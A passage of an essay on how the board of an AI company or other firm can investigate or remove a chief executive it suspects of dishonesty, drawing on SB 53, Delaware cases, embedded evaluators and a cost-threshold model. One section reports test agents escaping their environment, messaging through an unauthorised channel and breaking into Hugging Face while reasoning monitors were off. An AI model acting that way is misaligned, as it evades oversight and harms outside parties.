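Governments can help either the chief executive or the board. President Trump helped Huang, and an AI company that sells to the military or needs permits for data centres would find it hard to ignore a similar call. State officials might help a board by confirming that it had a serious reason for a dismissal, without publishing the reason. Members of the OpenAI foundation's mission committee, for example, must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and could describe their concerns there before a dismissal. An attorney general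 might, however, refuse to get involved.

### How would directors learn of a lie about safety?

A false statement about safety can be harder to catch than a false sales figure, which eventually conflicts with the bank balance. Statements about safety often concern tests that the company ran on an unreleased model, so outsiders may see nothing that contradicts them. The directors also have to work out whether the chief executive lied or didn't know the truth.

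OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 shows how difficult that can be. In July the company revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part, and some had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company later acknowledged that monitors meant to read the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

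Suppose a director had asked in June whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents properly. A chief executive who answered "yes" might have been lying, repeating what a manager had told him, or describing a system that worked everywhere except on this test. The director could not have told from the answer which of these was true. There is no public account of what the safety committee knew at the time.

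Kolter has a right to everything the company's board receives, including any further information about safety. This prevents managers from telling the board and leaving him out, but it doesn't help if they tell the board nothing. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. A committee with even three or four technical staff could read test logs and compare them with what managers had said. Christiano's expertise should help, but he is only one director. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A board would do well to judge its chief executive the same way where it can.

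Employees see much more, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to give some of them an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must pass these reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but may withhold a report from anyone accused in it. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

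This is an improvement on 2023, when Murati's screenshots reached the directors through Sutskever's disappearing email. But the law protects only employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. Murati's claim that Altman misreported what OpenAI's lawyers had said about a safety review might not have qualified. General California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but misleading a director about an internal procedure is often not illegal. A three-month wait for a report is also too long if a release is a week away.

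### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Whether employees use such channels depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

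A week later the three published a letter to several of OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied mishandling information and wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and they said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that it was his job to talk to METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details.

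OpenAI disputes this. On 9 October it called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not describe what the researchers had shared.

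Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising legitimate safety concerns, and no AI company can let each researcher decide which secrets to share outside the company. OpenAI may also be unable to give an example without disclosing the information it wanted to protect. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what the two sides have published.

Other employees are affected the same way whoever is right. If researchers knew exactly which message led to Korbak's firing, they could avoid sending a similar one. Since they don't, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. SB 53 gives them limited protection because it covers reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. The safety committee could reduce the damage by reading the investigation file itself and telling staff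 whether it agreed with the outcome.

### Evaluators inside the company

A week after the letter, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for delays.

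Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. A chief executive with something to hide could try to narrow their work, but a sudden restriction would itself warn the directors.

In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic may have made an honest mistake, but its directors now had a second opinion from people who had seen internal data. OpenAI's directors had no such second opinion in 2023.

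The public saw less of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors, who could ask for the full version and question METR's staff without managers in the room. They would still learn little about what was said in private, such as whether a chief executive had told two researchers different things, unless an employee was willing to tell them.

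## What can a board do when it distrusts the chief executive but lacks examples?

A board with no convincing example of its chief executive's dishonesty can take several steps before it has to decide whether to dismiss that person. It can start by keeping better records and asking harder questions, which take little effort. Later it can hire its own lawyers, investigate, or send the executive on leave. These steps may produce much better evidence, but the executive is also more likely to hear about them.

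### Records and questions

The directors of the invented scanner company had nothing in writing about Brandt. If the chair had written a dated note on the day of the March call, the board would not have had to rely on memory when the finance chief contradicted Brandt in May. A director writing such a note should record what the executive said, who else heard it and which document would confirm it, and leave out opinions about his character.

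Corporate lawyers mostly advise against this. Baker Botts' *Corporate Governance Field Guide* (2026) says that directors generally should not keep personal notes of board meetings, and should discard any they take. The law firm Wachtell Lipton warned in 2018 that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand such notes and use them to undermine the official minutes. It also advised directors to raise concerns aloud, because if a director emails a worry and a colleague settles it by telephone, only the worry stays on record. This advice is reasonable for a board approving a merger, but a board that follows it while distrusting its chief executive will end up like Brandt's, where several directors had sincere recollections but no proof.

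Directors can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the record in an official document, such as the minutes of a session held without managers. Delaware law now gives companies a reason to keep good minutes. Holmes, Crough and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* that since March 2025, shareholders who demand records can usually get only formal documents such as minutes and board papers. To get emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the emails are essential. But if the formal records are inadequate, a judge can order the company to produce their "functional equivalent". An executive who sues for severance can demand far more records than a shareholder. Directors who foresee a lawsuit must also keep whatever notes they already have.

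Written requests for documents can also supply evidence. If a director asks Brandt whether the customer has renewed, he can answer, "Yes, we're there," but if the director asks for the signed renewal, Brandt has to send it or explain why he can't. Directors have a strong right to such documents. In a 2020 dispute at the office-rental company WeWork, the Delaware judge Andre Bouchard ruled that managers cannot on their own withhold even legally privileged company information from a director.

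If the directors ask Brandt five pointed questions in a week, he will realize that they doubt him. They can avoid this by routinely asking for the documents behind every major claim, preferably from the executive's first day. Providing those documents takes an honest executive a few hours a month.

Leblanc's *Consulting Advice on Investigations into Possible CEO Misconduct* (2023) lists 26 warning signs, including a preference for oral reports, strong opposition to meetings of the independent directors alone, heavy use of slides, and stress or defensiveness in board meetings. Many honest executives use slides, and anyone who senses that the directors suspect them may look stressed. These signs are therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, though they are good reasons to ask for a document.

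### Talking to managers and auditors

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies' audit committees to meet separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors. Under Britain's corporate governance code, the chair should meet the non-executive directors without executives present. Meeting senior managers without the chief executive would help a suspicious board more, but neither rule requires it.

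Regular private meetings with directors protect managers who speak up. If every senior manager sees a director alone twice a year, Brandt can't tell which of them mentioned the supplier. But if the board holds its first such meeting just after a row with Brandt, the manager will probably have to explain it to him that afternoon.

Leblanc also recommends including the views of the chief executive's direct subordinates in the annual evaluation, with a summary for the board. This may reveal a pattern that no single manager would report. But a summary can reduce a statement such as "he told me on 4 June that the board had agreed" to a score of three out of five for openness, so directors should also ask the evaluator for specific incidents. Auditors can help with anything that leaves a trace in the accounts. They could quickly have told Brandt's board whether a renewed contract existed, but not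 what Brandt had said about it.

### Whose lawyers?

A board considering whether to investigate or dismiss its chief executive needs legal advice, but the company's usual lawyers work with that executive every week, and Leblanc does not regard them as independent. The facts of *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, a Delaware Supreme Court ruling (Jacobs, 2014), support his view. Eldon Klaassen was the founder and chief executive of Allegro, a software company. When a director told him in 2012 that three directors' votes would be enough to remove him, he checked with the company's general counsel, who confirmed that the board had the power to do so, and he later asked again. The outside directors had meanwhile consulted a different law firm about replacing him.

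Murphy and Hitchcock (2026), in *Investigating the C-Suite*, give the company's own lawyers a larger role. An outside firm would run the inquiry, while the in-house lawyers would manage its scope and timing and help the firm find documents and witnesses. Murphy and Hitchcock report that outside firms have more than once proposed the most severe discipline for an executive, and that in-house lawyers then put some of the findings in context. This may well have prevented injustices. But a lawyer who reports to the chief executive should not influence the findings of an inquiry into the chief executive. Leblanc's stricter rule, under which in-house lawyers give practical help only when the outside firm asks for it, seems better for that case.

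A chief executive who sits on the board may also be entitled to read its lawyers' advice. *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013) concerned a hotel company whose directors had planned a large transaction without telling a fellow director, Jason Kalisman. Days before the vote, the company's lawyer told him that nothing was under consideration. Laster ruled that the company could not use legal privilege to keep the earlier advice from Kalisman, because Delaware law treats every director as a client of the board's lawyers. The exceptions are a prior agreement, a committee that the board forms openly, and a conflict plain enough that the director can no longer expect to be a client.

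If Brandt is a director and the other directors secretly take legal advice on dismissing him, he may be able to read that advice when he sues. If they openly form a committee to protect the advice, he learns that something is going on. A board can largely avoid this choice by setting up a permanent committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, before anyone is under suspicion. It can also ask a new chief executive to agree in advance that the committee's advice will stay private.

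### Investigating without losing the evidence

A board can start an investigation without a proven example. *Internal Investigations Special Committees Resource* (2017) lists occasions for forming a committee of independent directors, including when a board "plausibly suspects" personal misconduct by senior managers. In *Scoundrels In The C-Suite*, Larcker and Tayan consider investigating credible allegations part of a board's duty. According to Leblanc, directors may investigate simply because they don't know what happened.

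He expects the whole process to take 60 to 90 days, an estimate based on his experience rather than data. Keeping it secret for that long is difficult. Murphy and Hitchcock expect employees to tell colleagues, or even the boss, about their interviews even if lawyers ask them not to. A notice asking staff to keep documents can also start rumours. Murphy and Hitchcock suggest holding interviews close together, or at the same time, so witnesses have less chance to compare accounts.

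A leak can be expensive. *Nvidia board weighs Huang’s future as shares tumble* (The Irish Times, 2026) says Nvidia's shares fell as much as 10% after reports that its board was preparing to oust Jensen Huang. The directors accepted his resignation only days after opening their inquiry, long before an inquiry of ordinary length could have produced any findings.

Murphy and Hitchcock think it is often wise to tell the executive about an investigation, because he is usually an important witness and may know where to find evidence. They would first consider whether he is likely to destroy documents or get his subordinates to agree on a story. In their experience, executives under investigation very often pressure witnesses. Waiting is also risky, because people forget what they heard, some leave the company, and a manager who confided in a director in June may have accepted a promotion from Brandt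 by September.

A board with only a few doubts may not need three months. Brandt's directors have three incidents to check, and about five people know the facts. Lawyers for a committee could copy the relevant emails on Friday evening, interview the finance chief and the head of engineering on Saturday, and put the results to Brandt on Sunday. The board would learn whether the three stories are true before he could influence the witnesses. It would not learn everything he had ever misreported, but it could then decide whether it needed a longer inquiry.

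### Warnings, conditions and leave

Leblanc recommends that boards try smaller measures before a formal investigation. The chair and another director can speak to the executive and file a note of the conversation. If that fails, the board can send a letter of concern or a reprimand, arrange coaching, or even order a two-week holiday. Coaching might help an executive who speaks carelessly, but it may only teach a deliberate liar to lie more convincingly.

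Conditions work best when the board can check them without relying on the executive. Brandt's board could have the finance chief send it major contracts directly, and forbid Brandt to dismiss a senior manager without its approval, which would also protect witnesses. A warning gives Brandt time to hire a lawyer and look for allies, but it can also strengthen the board's case. If he misleads the directors again after they have told him in writing what they expect, he can hardly claim he misunderstood.

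The warning has to be clear. The board of Ireland's health service described its meetings with Anne O'Connor in June and October 2026 as formal reviews, according to The Dublin Channel. In a statement quoted in the blog post *The HSE leadership crisis rumbles on…* (WorldbyStorm, 2026), she called them "routine objectives meetings". She also said she had not known that the board had begun an "escalated process" in September, and that she first learned her job was at risk in a video call at 7.30 on a Saturday morning. The board had voted to remove her two days earlier. If her account is right, a plain letter in September would have been fairer to her and might have spared the board its later apology.

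Putting the chief executive on leave keeps them out of the office while the board investigates. Murphy and Hitchcock call it "extreme but often necessary", especially when the early evidence strongly suggests misconduct or when the executive would obstruct the inquiry. Leblanc favours paid leave, an acting chief executive and a clear message that staff should not draw adverse conclusions. Some staff will draw them anyway. Many American contracts let executives resign and collect severance if the company takes away their duties, so the board should read the contract before imposing leave.

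At a company as famous as OpenAI, putting the chief executive on leave would make headlines, and the executive's supporters could start campaigning before the board had found anything. Unlike an immediate dismissal, though, leave would let the directors truthfully answer demands for evidence by saying they were still checking, and they could end it without admitting that they had dismissed the wrong person.

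### Dismissing without cause

A board that decides to dismiss its chief executive without cause doesn't need to have finished any of this, but it must hold a valid vote. Allegro's directors warned Klaassen in September 2012 that his job was in jeopardy, and one of them explained what he would have to do to keep it. They later decided to remove him at the board meeting on 1 November but did not tell him beforehand, because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees. One director also emailed him a false reason for inviting the company's top lawyer to the meeting.

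The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the removal. Directors have no right to advance notice of what the board will discuss at a regular meeting, unless the company's own rules give them one. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* (2014) says the ruling strongly implies that a special meeting requires notice of the specific business to be discussed. Directors who want to surprise the chief executive should therefore wait for the next regular meeting, which could be seven weeks away on a board that meets seven times a year.

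The court did not approve of the false email. A judge can undo a board's decision if directors deceived a colleague to achieve it, but Klaassen had lost his right to complain by helping his successor and acting for months as if the removal were valid. In 2021 the same court upheld a ruling against a former chief executive who had used deception to regain control of a company (*Delaware high court agrees proof of director deception is enough*, 2021). Directors may therefore keep quiet about a planned dismissal, but they should not lie about it, especially when they are removing someone for dishonesty.

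### How certain does the board need to be?

How sure a board should be before removing a chief executive depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that keeping an untrustworthy executive would do the organisation 30 units of harm and removing a trustworthy one would do 10. If *p* is the probability that the executive is untrustworthy, the expected harm is 30*p* from keeping the executive and 10(1 − *p*) from removal. The two are equal when *p* is 25%, so removal is worthwhile above that.

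This assumes that the removal holds. Suppose instead that there is a chance *r* that the board will have to take the executive back, and that a reversal costs 8 in disruption and lost authority. If the executive is untrustworthy, the organisation then also bears the cost of 30 that the board was trying to avoid. Writing *L* for the 30, *W* for the 10 and *K* for the 8, the expected cost of attempting a removal is:

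(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*W* + *r*(*pL* + *K*)

Setting this equal to *pL*, the expected cost of doing nothing, and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* = [*W*(1 − *r*) + *rK*] / [(1 − *r*)(*L* + *W*)]

If half of removals are reversed, the threshold rises from 25% to (5 + 4) / (0.5 × 40), or 45%.

| Chance that the removal is reversed | How sure the board must be that the executive is untrustworthy |
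|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 75% | 85% |

If the chance of reversal is above about 79%, the threshold passes 100%, and even a board that is certain would do better not to attempt a removal. A board that is 40% sure should not attempt one with a 50% chance of reversal, but if it can cut that chance to 25% by finding a successor and preparing the staff, it should go ahead on the same evidence.

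A popular executive is therefore safer than an equally dishonest unpopular one. Directors may also misjudge the chance that a removal will be reversed. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang six days after its chairman said it did not intend to.

The harm from a reversal may also be well above 8. Three of the four directors who removed Sam Altman lost their seats when he returned, so a failed removal can leave a board without the directors most willing to question the chief executive. If the harm from a reversal is 16, a board with a 50% chance of being reversed needs to be 65% sure.

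The harm from keeping an untrustworthy executive matters even more. If an AI company's directors put that harm at 300 instead of 30 because of the danger to the public, and the chance of reversal is 50%, the threshold falls to about 6%. A director could use this reasoning to justify dismissing almost anyone by imagining a large enough disaster. Before relying on such a number, the board should at least be able to describe how this executive's dishonesty would lead to the harm.

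The board can use the same costs to decide whether to check the evidence first. In the earlier example, ten stories from one informant made it 15% likely that the executive was untrustworthy, so keeping the executive would have an expected cost of about 4.5. If the board checked two of the stories and both passed, the probability rose to 77% and the board should remove the executive, but both would pass only about 7% of the time. If true stories always pass, a failed check means the informant had a grudge, and the probability drops back to 10%. Assuming that any removal holds, checking reduces the expected cost by about 1.5. The board should therefore check unless it expects the delay and the risk of a leak to cost more than that.

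### Preparing the announcement

Before it votes, the board needs a successor who has heard the case for removal and agreed to serve even if the staff object. OpenAI's directors appointed an interim chief executive who soon worked to bring Altman back. Allegro's directors asked a fellow director, Raymond Hood, weeks in advance, and he agreed to take over. Klaassen, the chief executive they removed, later claimed that Hood had voted to remove him because he wanted the job, so it is better to choose a successor who has neither gathered the evidence nor voted on it.

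The public statement can be general, but all of it must be true. A board that has lost confidence in its chief executive can say so. It should mention a review only if it held one that an employee would recognise as such. Skadden's *Crisis in the C Suite* (2021) advises boards to plan for leaks and to give consistent answers to everyone who asks. It also tells directors not to be afraid of saying "We don't know yet", as long as they explain what they are doing about it. A board without good examples may find this the most useful advice, because the answer is honest and doesn't commit the directors to an accusation they can't yet support.

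Some people need to hear more on the first day. Before managers write to the staff, the board should brief perhaps ten senior managers and the largest investors in confidence, and it could give them one or two checked examples that do not identify a witness. OpenAI's directors told managers so little that the managers' own memo mostly ruled out possible reasons for the removal. Managers who had heard a checked example could at least tell their teams that one existed, even if they could not repeat it.

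Confidential briefings also have risks. A US listed company cannot give important information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it secret. Those who agree generally cannot trade the shares until the information is public, so some will refuse to be briefed. The directors should leave the lawyers' report out of the briefings to protect legal privilege. Somebody will probably leak what the directors say, so the briefings should add detail to the public statement without contradicting it. The managers may also decide that the example is trivial and join the opposition. No study seems to have tested whether such briefings make a removal less likely to be reversed.

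The board can ask everyone else to wait for an independent report, and people wait more patiently if they have a date. But Leblanc warns against promising any time frame, because a rushed committee is easier to challenge in court. OpenAI's second interim chief executive promised a report within thirty days, at most half the time Leblanc allows. A board could instead set a firm date for a progress statement and promise to release the findings when they are ready.

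The board should also decide at the start how much it will publish. Murphy and Hitchcock advise companies to consider early whether they may later want to give up privilege, and to organise the investigation accordingly. The investigators could write the facts and the legal advice in separate documents, so that the board can release the facts more safely. A board that dismisses the executive before the report is finished should think about what it will do if the report clears them. It may be too late for the executive to return, but the board can still correct the record publicly and pay compensation.

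### When preparation becomes a search for pretexts

Directors who have already made up their minds can use all these steps to build a case against the executive. They keep notes only when he gets something wrong, ask questions until he slips, and tell their lawyers to keep looking. Almost anyone under that kind of scrutiny for six months will say something inaccurate. A jury may also reasonably wonder what the board was trying to achieve if the notes begin a week after Brandt opposed a merger the chair wanted.

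Some procedures make it easier for directors to keep an open mind, though none can guarantee it. Directors should note when Brandt's statements turned out to be true as well as when they seemed suspicious, since ten true statements could offset ten suspicious ones. Before the inquiry starts, they can write down what answer would satisfy them about each incident and ask one director to argue Brandt's side.

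The investigators need a defined scope. Skadden warns against letting an inquiry spread, but also tells boards to follow up related complaints. In Brandt's case, a second misreported customer contract would be related, but an old expense claim would not. Murphy and Hitchcock want interim findings limited to "facts adduced to date", without commentary, which should make it harder for directors to infer a verdict from an unfinished investigation.

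The most important safeguard is to hear the executive before voting. Leblanc would give the executive the allegations in good time, access to the relevant documents, a lawyer, a chance to address both the committee and the board, and written reasons for the decision. He would also let the executive question hostile witnesses, directly or through someone else, but that could frighten off the managers whose evidence the board needs most. The committee's lawyer can put Brandt's questions to a witness without telling Brandt who the witness is, but this won't protect the head of engineering, whose story would identify him. If the head of engineering does not agree to let Brandt hear the story, the board should give it little weight, because the board cannot know how Brandt would have answered.

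The hearing can be short. The board can secure the documents, interview the most exposed witnesses, put Brandt on leave and give him a few days to reply in writing. He may produce a letter from the supplier that explains the delay, or an email in which a director did praise his pay plan. Either would help the board avoid a mistake. If his reply instead contradicts the documents, the board will have a false statement, in writing and dated, to cite as the kind of example it lacked.
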